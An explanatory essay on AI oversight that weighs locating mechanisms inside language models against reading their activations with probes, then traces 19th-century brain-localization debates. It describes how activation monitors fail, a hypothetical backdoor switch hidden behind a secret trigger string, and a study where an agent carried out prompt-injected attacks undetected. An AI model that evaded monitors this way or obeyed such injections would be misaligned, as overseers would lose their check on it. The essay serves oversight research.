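# Does Oversight of AI Need a Localizable Mechanism or Only a Readable One?

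## Weights, activations and what oversight has to do

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Oversight means checking what the model does and stepping in when it does something harmful. Most oversight works from the outside. People test the model on prepared questions, filter its answers, or have a second model review them. Whoever runs the model can also look inside it, because every number in the computation is in the memory of machines they control.

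One way to study a model's behaviour is to search for the parts of the model that produce it. This is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Another way is to take a measurement that rises when the behaviour is under way, without identifying which parts produced it. Such measurements are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the detectors that Google runs on public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Whether safety monitoring needs to locate the parts that produce a behaviour, or only to detect the behaviour, depends on what people want the monitoring to achieve.

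### Inside a transformer

Modern AI assistants use a design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model.

Each layer has two kinds of components, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to each of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, then outputs a weighted mix of them. The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the vector it receives and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that number.

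None of these parts replaces the vector that came in. Each adds its output to it, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the total at one position after layer L as a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

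Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and each bracket holds what one layer's heads and neurons added. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), this stream is the only channel between parts in different layers. So whatever a head adds in layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it, and any later part can use or amplify it.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training. They define the model and stay the same for every user and every question. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every word. A single neuron has both. The pattern it adds to the stream is a fixed row of weights, while how much of that pattern it adds is an activation, which may be zero for one token and large for the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,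 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to directions instead of single neurons. A vector of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a property such as "the model is about to refuse this request" often varies along one line through that space. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and most of the simple tools for reading activations rely on it.

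### Where a mechanism is, how it works, and whether anyone can read its state

People who say they have "found" a behaviour inside a model may mean any of three things. They may know where the mechanism is, in the sense that changing some part of the model changes the behaviour. They may know how it works, meaning the steps by which the parts turn input into output. Or they may be able to tell from the activations whether it is currently active. It is possible to know any one of these without the others. Barez and colleagues stress that locating a part with a strong effect on a behaviour does not explain the computation, and that the part may be only a small piece of the mechanism.

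A behaviour is localizable when someone can change a small, identifiable part of the model with a predictable and selective effect on that behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition, which requires a compact feature, direction, site or component where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably. The effect must be selective because damaging half the model can also stop a behaviour. Li and colleagues also point out that localizability requires more than the presence of information inside the model. A real computation can be spread over many parts and have no compact site. A failed search for a site proves little, since the method may have been too weak to find one that exists.

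A property is readable when a simple readout recovers it from activations on new cases better than a baseline does. New cases matter because a readout can memorise the examples used to build it. The readout has to be simple because a complicated one may compute the property even if the model never represented it. The baseline shows whether the activations are needed at all. When Li and colleagues tested whether activations revealed certain steps in a model's written reasoning about security flaws, their readouts scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers given only the text did about as well. The activations contained the information, but on this evidence the text alone was enough to recover it.

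Readability also leaves open whether the model uses the information. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer takes up.

The word "where" is also ambiguous, because a location can be in the weights or in the activations. A location in the activations is something like "the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token, along this direction". Researchers find such locations by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the behaviour carries over. A location in the weights is a set of stored numbers learned in training. The two can differ. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Weight Patching* that a part can look decisive in the activations because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier parts, while the capability is mostly in those earlier parts' weights.

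Their method instead copies weights between two models of identical design, one of which has had extra training in, say, following instructions. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from the model with extra training into the other, hold the input fixed, and measure how much of the first model's internal signature appears. A large effect makes that part a candidate for where training stored the difference between these two particular models, which is a narrower claim than saying the capability is located there.

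Overseers have to repeat a change to a model's activations on every run, so it protects only the copies that someone is supervising. A change to the weights is saved in the model file, so any later copy of that file includes it.

### Probes, alarms and error rates

The standard simple readout is the linear probe. To build one, a developer collects examples with known labels, such as requests that do and do not seek help with an attack, runs them through the model, and records the activation vector h at one chosen layer. A fitting procedure then finds a vector w and a number b that best separate the two groups. From then on the probe computes

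score = w·h + b

and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results, so it measures how far h extends along the direction w. The entries of w belong to the probe. They are no part of the model's own weights, and running the probe changes nothing in the model.

In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the vectors come from a middle layer of the model and the probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. The probe adds very little computation, because the model computes h anyway. A probe that developers run on a model in use is called an activation monitor.

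A monitor can raise false alarms or miss harmful cases, and the choice of threshold T trades one kind of error against the other. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that do. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. Even a small false-positive rate can create a lot of work. At 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day produces ten thousand false alarms a day for someone to deal with.

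Research papers mostly report a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, sometimes written AUC). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how well a probe will work as an alarm at a given threshold.

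Suppose a monitor scores ten out of a hundred harmless cases higher than every harmful case, and the other ninety lower than every harmful case. Its AUROC is 0.90, which sounds good, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of harmless cases is above every harmful case's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

Something close to this has happened in an experiment. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an AI agent that had just taken in a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One of them had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out the attack. (Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the sample fell slightly short.)

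Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Four tasks

"Monitoring" and "oversight" cover several jobs, and evidence that suffices for one may be useless for another.

The most immediate task of oversight is detecting a behaviour as it happens, one input at a time. A detector succeeds if it raises an alarm early enough for the operator to act, at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate.

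To remove or repair a behaviour, an engineer has to change the model so that the behaviour no longer occurs and everything else works as before. A correlation alone is of little help here, because the engineer needs to know what to change and what else depends on it.

A claim that a behaviour is absent covers every input, including those nobody has tried. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so Barez and colleagues list absence among the claims for which people most need to study mechanisms. They also warn that such a study can easily mislead. In their hypothetical case, a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception, but the circuit may be in the other 70%. They want such reports to state which parts the team searched and to limit their claims to those parts.

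The last task is keeping assurance valid after an update. Developers continue to train models after release, which is called fine-tuning, and each round changes the weights, so earlier findings describe the old model. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one version of a model performs worse on another, and that the parts carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Knowledge of where a mechanism is located can therefore also become outdated, and whether it lasts longer than a probe is an empirical question.

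### A hundred components and one switch

A made-up case shows how a property can be readable when no single part carries it. Suppose that one hundred components, some heads and some neurons, each add 0.01 to the residual stream along the same direction for a certain kind of request, and nothing along it for other requests. A harmful behaviour occurs when the total passes 0.5. A probe aligned with that direction and placed after the last component reads 1.00 on these requests and 0 on all others. With the threshold T at 0.5, it makes no errors.

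An engineer tries to find the responsible part by ablation, which means deleting components one at a time to see what changes. The engineer restores each component before deleting the next, so each deletion lowers the total only to 0.99 and the behaviour still occurs. All hundred tests give null results, although these hundred components are the entire source of the signal. To stop the behaviour this way, the engineer must delete fifty of them together, which lowers the total to exactly 0.50 but also removes whatever else those fifty did.

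The probe gives no hint of any of this. It would also read 1.00 if a single component had added the whole amount.

There is still a small place to intervene, though, and it is in the activations. Subtracting 0.6 along the direction, just after the last of the hundred, leaves 0.40 and stops the behaviour. So the behaviour is localizable to an activation site while the signal behind it has no small home in the weights. (The case says nothing about the parts that respond to the total. If one neuron did all of that work, deleting that neuron would be enough, and the behaviour would have a location in the weights after all.)

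A behaviour can also be localizable when overseers have no probe that can read it. Suppose that one neuron acts as a switch, becoming active only when a prompt contains a particular string of twelve characters, and that one weight connects this neuron to the computation that produces the harmful behaviour. Setting that weight to zero removes the behaviour and changes nothing else, so the behaviour is fully localizable. But to train a probe for it, a developer would need examples containing the string, and nobody who oversees the model knows the string. On every other input the neuron's activation is zero, so the activations hold no trace of the switch. The signal would become measurable when the string appeared in a prompt, but overseers would not have a probe trained to detect it.

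A language model can depend heavily on individual weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed individual weights that earlier researchers had singled out in five models, and all five models collapsed. In the smallest, OLMo-1B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and zeroing those had no measurable effect.

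Super weights are easier to find than the imagined switch because they act on every input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 samples of ordinary text, so anyone who runs the model can find them. Zeroing the switch while the model processes ordinary text changes nothing, so an engineer who deleted weights one by one without the trigger string in the prompt would miss it, just as the search by ablation missed the hundred components.

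## Arguments for requiring a location and for accepting a readout

The hundred components and the hidden switch are invented cases, so they don't show how real models work, but they help explain why people disagree about what oversight should require. People who worry mainly about dangers like the switch will want to find the responsible part, while people who expect most behaviours to resemble the hundred components will accept a good measurement. Both sides have several arguments, most of which apply to only one or two of the four tasks.

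### The case for finding the mechanism

One argument takes its standard from software, where an engineer finds the faulty routine, changes it and checks the result. For a language model it goes like this:

1. Overseers need to know whether a behaviour can occur while the mechanism they are watching is inactive.
2. They can look for such a case only if they have identified the mechanism.
3. So overseers need to identify the mechanism, and a signal that usually accompanies the behaviour is not enough.

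In the demanding version of this "debuggability" argument, the engineer specifies a set of inputs, D, and searches it for counterexamples, meaning inputs that produce the behaviour while the mechanism is inactive or activate the mechanism without producing the behaviour. The engineer then changes the mechanism and finally proves that the change removed the behaviour everywhere in D and broke nothing else there.

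D has to be limited. A form with five fields and twenty permitted values in each has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible inputs, and a computer can run the model on all of them. But there are about 10²³⁵ prompts of fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a claim about all of those needs a proof. Supporters of debuggability don't expect anyone to prove that a large model never produces harmful output. They point out that nobody can prove a web browser will never crash either, though engineers can prove that particular routines in it handle memory safely.

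Much of this would work with a probe in place of the mechanism. Testers can search for inputs on which the behaviour occurs but the probe's score stays low, without knowing a location. A probe can't replace the mechanism in the proof, which has to reason about the weights that act on D, though there may be a great many of those weights. Supporters of the argument accept that mechanisms can overlap and back each other up, and that more than one explanation may be correct. They have shown that a proof requires someone to specify the parts, which could mean all hundred of them. A short list would make the proof easier, but they haven't shown that the list will be short. If the argument is right, a team that has identified a mechanism should find failures that a team with a probe and the same budget misses.

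The need to repair models is a more direct reason to want a location. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, looks forward to "surgical edits" that fix a model's faults, and compares them with the debugging that software engineers take for granted. The reasoning is that a permanent repair has to change the weights, and that engineers can change them selectively only if they know which weights contribute to the behaviour and what else those weights do.

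*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), by a group based largely at Goodfire, argues that most existing accounts of what goes on inside a model don't tell an engineer which weights to edit. It criticises methods that record activations at different layers and fit simple functions to the steps between them. The fitted functions have a different form from the network's own operations, so it is hard to match any part of the account to particular weights. An engineer also cannot easily use such an account to predict what the model will do on kinds of input that the study left out.

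Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the weights themselves into simple pieces. They have done this for a model with 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They report that they can trace how strongly one piece influences another but have not yet explained what the pieces compute together. They also report that a deliberate search can find combinations of supposedly idle pieces whose removal drastically changes the output.

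Training changes a model's weights without anyone knowing which ones need to change, so the repair argument is weak where it assumes that an engineer must know this. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a method that starts from activations. They run the same input with two contrasting prompts, take the difference between the resulting activations, and train a small set of added weights until the model's activations shift by that difference. They can then merge the added weights into the model permanently, without having to find a mechanism.

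The best reply is that such training ensures only that the activations change. The model might still produce the behaviour through another mechanism, and the engineer will learn of side effects only by testing for them. If the repair argument is right, edits aimed at a located part should be more selective and harder to undo than edits of the same size made without regard to location.

### Inputs nobody tested and properties nobody named

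The most ambitious hope is that a mechanism will still describe the model on untested inputs. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, likens a fix that nobody understands to toggling settings in broken software until it happens to work. Such a fix may stop working at any time. People who know why a method works can better predict which changes would break it, and may get a warning before it fails.

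Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, argues that safety requires claims about the worst case, such as "a model will never lie", while machine learning normally deals in averages. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features (the properties it represents internally), then by going through it they could in some sense cover everything the model might do. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

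Both hopes assume that the mechanism found on familiar inputs is also the one the model uses on unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a case where this was at best partly true in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

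A mathematician who commented on the OpenAI essay raised the more general worry that every small region of inputs might have a mechanistic explanation without any single explanation covering them all.

Supporters of requiring a location can answer that a good account of a mechanism includes the conditions under which it operates, so the effect of a change of format should be predictable. This claim can be tested by checking whether researchers who know the mechanism predict which new inputs will change the behaviour better than people who have only seen the model's past answers.

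The remaining argument for requiring a location is that developers can build probes only for dangers someone has thought of, so they would have none for the hidden switch. Olah adds that a search for a named property can seem to succeed when it has failed. Suppose a vision model has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A linear probe on the earlier layer can combine those features to predict very accurately whether a picture contains a dog's head. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model already has a dog-head detector in that layer.

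This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but it also applies to most searches for a location. A researcher who patches activations or deletes components must first choose a behaviour on which to measure the effect. Someone unaware of the twelve-character switch would not have known to test for what it did. Only a search that lists all the parts and then determines what each one does would avoid this problem, and no one has done this on a large model.

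### From a mechanism to a place

Several of these arguments go from "there is a mechanism" to "it sits in one place" without justifying the step. The first claim is almost trivially true, since a model's outputs come from its weights and its input, so each behaviour comes from some set of weights. But that set need not be small, serve only that behaviour, or be the same for every input. It may not be unique either, since several different circuits in one network can each reproduce the same behaviour.

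The tasks depend on these extra claims to different degrees. Selective repair requires a set of weights that does little besides produce the behaviour, and it is much easier if the set is small. Applying a finding to new inputs requires that the same set produce the behaviour on those inputs. Certifying that a behaviour is absent requires some assurance that no other set could produce it.

The strongest answer for those who want locations is that developers might build models in which behaviours are confined to small parts of the network. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares a circuit published in 2022, which had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, with newer circuits for behaviours of similar complexity, which need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits come from models that researchers trained from scratch to be easier to interpret,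 so they are little evidence about the models people use today, but they suggest that localizability is partly a design choice.

### Fodor's question

The case for doing without a location is older than language models. In 1999 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked in the London Review of Books why newspapers and funders cared so much about where in the brain things happen. He thought it did matter whether mental functions have their own places, because a brain that does different tasks in different places may well do them in different ways. But he questioned what anyone learns from knowing where those places are.

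Fodor used the example of a car engine. Understanding the carburettor means knowing that it mixes air into the petrol. Knowing where it is adds nothing to your understanding of how the engine works, so its location shouldn't matter "unless you're thinking of having it taken out". He made the same exception for brain surgeons, who need to know what to avoid cutting.

In a letter responding to Fodor, Graham Kemp, of the University of Liverpool, agreed that the carburettor's position explains nothing by itself, but thought it would be useful to discover that it is connected to the inlet port. The neuroscientist Steven Rose defended scanning as part of a theory of the whole system, while warning that a region active during thoughts about teapots is not where those thoughts are stored. Fodor replied to a later letter that researchers who merely map which regions light up have only a camera and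 no hypothesis to test. The neuroscientists Ito, Hearne and colleagues have since made a similar point in *Discovering the Computational Relevance of Brain Network Organization* (2019), arguing that localizing information in the brain is not enough because researchers also have to find out how it got there.

Fodor's exception matters as much as his question for oversight. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour, like a surgeon, needs to know where to intervene, but an operator who wants an alarm can run a good one without knowing which attention heads produced the signal.

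Kemp's reply is stronger for language models than for brains, because the model file records every connection, so anyone who locates a component can also see what it connects to. But the connections narrow down which components use an attention head's output less than one might hope, since any later component can read what the head adds to the residual stream.

Fodor's complaint about brain scans is also a problem for anyone who cites him in favour of readouts. Probes, like those scans, record activity that accompanies a task, so his remark about the camera applies to both.

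### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people could ever use a full account of a model's mechanisms, even if researchers managed to produce one. Their argument comes down to size:

1. The abilities of an advanced model are in its weights, a file of terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte.
3. An explanation about a billion times shorter than the model will leave out the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers.
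4. Unusual cases are often where the risks arise.
5. So a usable explanation will fail where safety most needs it.

They add that if a paragraph did capture the model, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They recommend starting from large-scale properties, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

The premises are plausible for an explanation of the whole model, but an overseer rarely needs one. One sentence can fully describe the imagined switch, however large the model is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend nearly the opposite premise, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. Each view could be right about different behaviours in the same model.

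A commenter on the OpenAI essay offers a better version of the compression argument. Suppose someone has plenty of time and needs to answer only one question about a model. They can be certain of the answer only if they show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it, so they still have to deal with all the detail. The commenter adds that self-repair, in which other components make up for a deleted one, makes it hard to get even a roughly reliable answer. This version applies mainly to certifying that a behaviour is absent, and has little force against finding or removing a mechanism that is present.

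A harder problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott is that a probe is also a very short summary. A probe for a vector of 5,000 numbers takes up about ten kilobytes at two bytes per number. If short summaries leave out unusual cases, probes should too. The case for readouts must therefore also assume that large-scale patterns in the activations stay reliable on unusual inputs where simple accounts of mechanisms fail. The weather comparison makes this conceivable, but it isn't evidence about language models. That evidence would have to come from testing probes and mechanistic accounts on the same rare inputs.

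### Circuits and population states

Neuroscience offers a more developed reason to put the activations first. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*, Barack and Krakauer (2021) contrast two ways to explain thinking. The first, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains it by particular neurons and their connections, as Sherrington explained reflexes. The second, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space and explains thinking by how that point moves or how the brain converts one such space into another.

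Barack and Krakauer's main example is an experiment in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. In the circuit explanation, neurons in one area respond to motion and send signals to neurons in a second area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in the second area don't individually add up evidence. The running total appears when researchers combine the activity of many neurons. They conclude that the state of the population is the main part of the explanation, and that the wiring explains how the population comes to behave as it does.

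Zou and colleagues, with Dan Hendrycks again as senior author, applied this view to language models. They treat patterns across many neurons as the basic unit of study and extract a direction for a concept such as honesty, typically from 5 to 128 examples. They also argue that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully, even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers.

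That last inference is premature. A network that survives the loss of a layer has redundancy, but it can still be made of separate parts. The behaviour driven by the hundred components, for example, would survive the loss of any forty-nine. The layer experiments do count against the idea that each function has a single indispensable location.

The two kinds of explanation can also be seen as answers to different questions. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. They apply it to deception by asking what counts as deceiving, how a model represents the truth alongside an intention to hide it, and which parts carry out the deception and whether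 they are in one place. He, Achterberg and colleagues think a full understanding needs all three levels. An overseer with one specific task may need less, though the scheme doesn't determine how much.

### From a signal to its use

The case for readouts also relies on a doubtful inference, that a model uses whatever information can be read from it. Barack and Krakauer do not make this inference. They reserve the word "representation" for states that the system itself uses to produce behaviour, and they require an explanation to include how those states change. A high probe score shows neither that the model uses a state nor how that state changes, so accepting their view of the brain is not yet a reason to trust a probe.

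Zou and colleagues say that reading activations gives evidence only of correlation, and they list three kinds of experiment that go further. To test for a causal effect, researchers can strengthen or suppress a pattern of activations and see whether behaviour changes. To test whether the pattern is necessary, they can remove it and measure what the model can no longer do. They can also remove the whole concept, put back only the pattern, and see whether the ability returns, which would suggest that the pattern is sufficient. Most of Zou and colleagues' own experiments test for correlation or for a causal effect.

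A monitor can rely on a signal that the model never uses, provided the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour. Similarly, a smoke detector works even though smoke plays no part in keeping the fire burning.

If the model doesn't use a signal, further training or a clever attacker can remove it without impairing the behaviour being monitored, whereas suppressing a signal that the behaviour depends on should weaken the behaviour too. For detection, evidence that the model uses the signal is therefore a reason to expect a monitor to keep working, but an operator can do without that evidence as long as conditions stay the same. One testable prediction is that probes on signals the model uses should hold up better under attack and after updates than equally accurate probes on signals it doesn't use.

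### One fallible layer among several

Some interpretability researchers think that both sides expect too much. They think no current method, whether based on a model's internals or only on its behaviour, will give highly reliable assurance about systems far more capable than people. Today's interpretability tools miss features, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. A model may also contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside its more regular mechanisms, and it is unclear whether someone would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to show that it has no mechanism for deception.

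These researchers still want the tools as one layer of defence among several. A probe that needs little compute can screen all the traffic and pass suspicious cases to a slower check that uses more resources. After a strange incident, people can study the model's internals for possible explanations and test them by other means. A tool that is often wrong can still help if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers.

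The benefit of a second monitor depends mostly on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful cases get past both, but if they miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing. If each also raises false alarms independently on 5% of harmless cases, an operator who responds to either monitor will face false alarms on almost 10% of harmless cases. It isn't safe to assume that a probe and a text classifier err independently, since both work from the same conversation.

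The sharpest objection to settling for layers comes from the OpenAI essay, which argues that many of the pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. Layers with the same unknown weakness would fail together, perhaps without warning. The essay's own alternative isn't ready either, because every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests the author can think of.

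## How neurologists argued over where functions sit in the brain

Fodor's question about brain scans came late in a dispute that had begun around 1800. Some physicians and physiologists held that each mental function has its own place in the brain, while others thought the brain, or at least its two large hemispheres, carries out all of them together. Both sides could test their claims by damaging or stimulating part of a brain and watching what changed, and both saw predictions fail. They often agreed about what an animal could still do but disagreed about what to call it.

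### Gall's organs and Flourens's birds

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician working in Vienna, divided the mind into 27 faculties, among them a memory for words, love of offspring and an instinct to kill. He reasoned that every faculty has its own organ in the brain, that a strong faculty has a large organ, and that the skull bulges over a large organ. By this reasoning, anyone could judge a person's character by feeling the bumps on their head. Gall examined the heads of people with a striking talent or vice, which made it easy to collect cases that fitted his theory and overlook the rest.

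Gall's list of faculties was as doubtful as his method, and no method can locate a faculty that doesn't exist. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, point out that many of the faculties he listed would not count as functions today, though language still would.

The French physiologist Jean Pierre Flourens replaced skull-reading with experiments. From the 1820s he cut away the hemispheres of living animals, often birds, and compared their behaviour before and after. He could remove a good deal from the front, back, top or side without abolishing any faculty. As he removed more, all the faculties weakened together and, past a certain point, disappeared together. He concluded that the hemispheres work as one organ, with no special seat for any faculty.

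Others repeated the operations and got different results. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud destroyed only the front of the hemispheres in pigeons, dogs and rabbits. The animals could still see, hear and move, but they no longer fed themselves or seemed to recognize the objects around them. He concluded that sensing and understanding depend on separate parts of the brain.

Even a question as simple as whether a pigeon can see without its hemispheres stayed open for decades. In the 1880s the Berlin physiologist Hermann Munk reported that complete removal made pigeons blind, and that those that could still see had scraps of hemisphere left. Max Schrader then removed the hemispheres from two more pigeons. They steered round obstacles and flew safely between perches, though only when something disturbed them. After they died, a pathologist confirmed that none of the cortex, the hemispheres' outer layer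 of grey matter, remained.

### Broca's patient and the electrified cortex

Flourens's view prevailed until 1861, when the Paris surgeon Paul Broca dissected the brain of a patient known as Tan, after the only word he could say, and found damage low in the left frontal lobe. According to *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgery, Broca confirmed the finding in twelve more patients. His claim was narrower than Gall's because he localized the ability to produce speech, and Tan seemed to understand much of what people said to him.

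Broca studied the surface of Tan's brain and kept it whole, so Nina Dronkers and colleagues could scan Broca's preserved specimens by MRI more than a century later. Alexandratou, Sefcikova and colleagues (2025), in *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, note that the scans showed larger damage than Broca had described, reaching further towards the middle of the brain. Broca's cases still connect speech with the left frontal region. But they don't show that injury to the patch of surface now called Broca's area is enough to abolish speech, because damage to deeper tissue, including fibres that link distant regions, may have caused part of the loss.

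In 1874, Carl Wernicke linked the understanding of language to an area in the temporal lobe. He already thought that, although each area had its own function, language depended on the connections between them. Genon and colleagues credit him with the first account of language as the work of a network.

Physiologists had long believed that the cortex did not respond to electricity. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied weak currents to the exposed cortex of dogs and produced movements on the opposite side of the body. Stimulating one spot moved the foreleg, another the hind leg, and others the neck and face. David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist in London, extended the work to monkeys and other animals to test an idea that John Hughlings Jackson had drawn from how epileptic fits spread through the body.

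One objection was that the current might spread through the cortex and act on something deeper. Ferrier answered that stimulating points a short distance apart produced quite different movements, while stimulating a part of the cortex nearer the base of the brain produced none. He also cited measurements by two French physiologists, François Franck and Albert Pitres. When they stimulated the cortex, the muscle contracted after about 0.045 seconds, not counting the time the signal took to travel down the nerves. When they removed the cortex and stimulated the fibres beneath it, the delay fell to about 0.030 seconds, so the cortex was adding a step of its own.

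The maps were less stable than this suggests. *Localization of Functions in the Cerebral Cortex*, an 1883 note, reports experiments on dogs by the physiologist Bochefontaine. A spot that produced a particular movement when stimulated could stop responding within 45 minutes, while a previously inactive spot began to produce the same movement. Bochefontaine sided with Flourens. Ferrier knew that repeated stimulation altered the cortex's responses and regarded such changes as a source of error in the maps.

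### The dog and the monkeys in London

Friedrich Goltz, professor of physiology in Strasbourg, distrusted all evidence from electrical stimulation and relied on removing tissue. He removed very large parts of dogs' brains, first by washing the tissue out with a jet of water and later by cutting or drilling it away, and had learned to keep the dogs alive for long periods afterward. In August 1881 he and Ferrier presented their results to the International Medical Congress in London, and both brought live animals.

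Goltz told the meeting that a dog could lose most of the grey matter of both hemispheres, including every supposed centre for movement and sensation, without lasting paralysis or the complete loss of any sense. Its senses were dull, its movements clumsy and its intelligence poor. Tyler and Malessa (2000), in *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory*, quote his warning that localization theories, like an apple, could "look very tempting and still have a worm inside". He also complained that the localizers disagreed about where their centres were and could not explain why animals recovered.

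Ferrier did not dispute what Goltz's dogs could do. He suggested that in dogs the structures beneath the cortex might be enough for these abilities, and warned against drawing general conclusions from one species. He and Gerald Yeo had been burning small areas of monkeys' brains with a hot wire, using antiseptic dressings to prevent inflammation, and then observing the animals for months.

That Thursday the audience went to King's College to see the animals. *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, an 1882 account based on the Lancet's report, describes a dog with large gaps in its skull that was slightly clumsy but otherwise hard to tell from a normal one, and that seemed to have considerable intelligence. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) says the dog walked about and avoided obstacles but showed no fear at the crack of a whip and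 ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face. The accounts differ on the dog's intelligence, but in both it was neither paralysed nor without its senses.

Ferrier showed two monkeys. He had destroyed the left motor area of one seven months earlier, and it had not used its right arm since. It could lift its right leg but not move it normally, and its facial weakness had cleared up after two weeks. The neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, who knew the condition from people with strokes, exclaimed "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!"). The other monkey climbed about normally but did not react when someone fired percussion caps near its head.

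A few days later the experimenters had the dog and the paralysed monkey killed under anaesthetic, and four examiners, Klein, Langley, Purser and Schäfer, took charge of the brains. On first inspection, the monkey's wound was where Ferrier had predicted. The dog's was smaller than Goltz had believed and had spared considerable areas of grey matter, including some that Ferrier regarded as motor centres.

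The detailed reports of 1883 complicated both findings. Langley (1883), in *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain*, complained that the pictures printed with the preliminary account were untrustworthy. One showed a thick mass of scar-like connective tissue as healthy cortex, which made the damage look smaller than it was. Schäfer found that the monkey had lost most of its motor area. It kept part of the regions for the leg and face, which fits the movements it could still make. But the wound also extended back into a region that Ferrier connected with sight.

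Ferrier and Yeo destroyed most of the uppermost fold of the temporal lobe on both sides of a monkey's brain and showed expert witnesses that it was deaf. They kept the monkey for almost another year, and it never gave a clear sign of hearing. A monkey with damage to the folds below could still hear. But the deaf monkey was only one case, and Schäfer later removed the same upper fold from other monkeys and reported that they were not deaf.

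### Why the examination did not end the argument

Most of the profession decided that Ferrier had won, and Tyler and Malessa think the demonstration did much to advance brain surgery. Goltz went on rejecting localized centres until his death in 1902. His earlier surgery had spared some tissue, so the obvious next step was to remove the entire cerebrum, and in 1892 he described dogs in which he had done so. One lived for eighteen months, and he reported evidence of all the functions that the localizers had placed in the missing parts.

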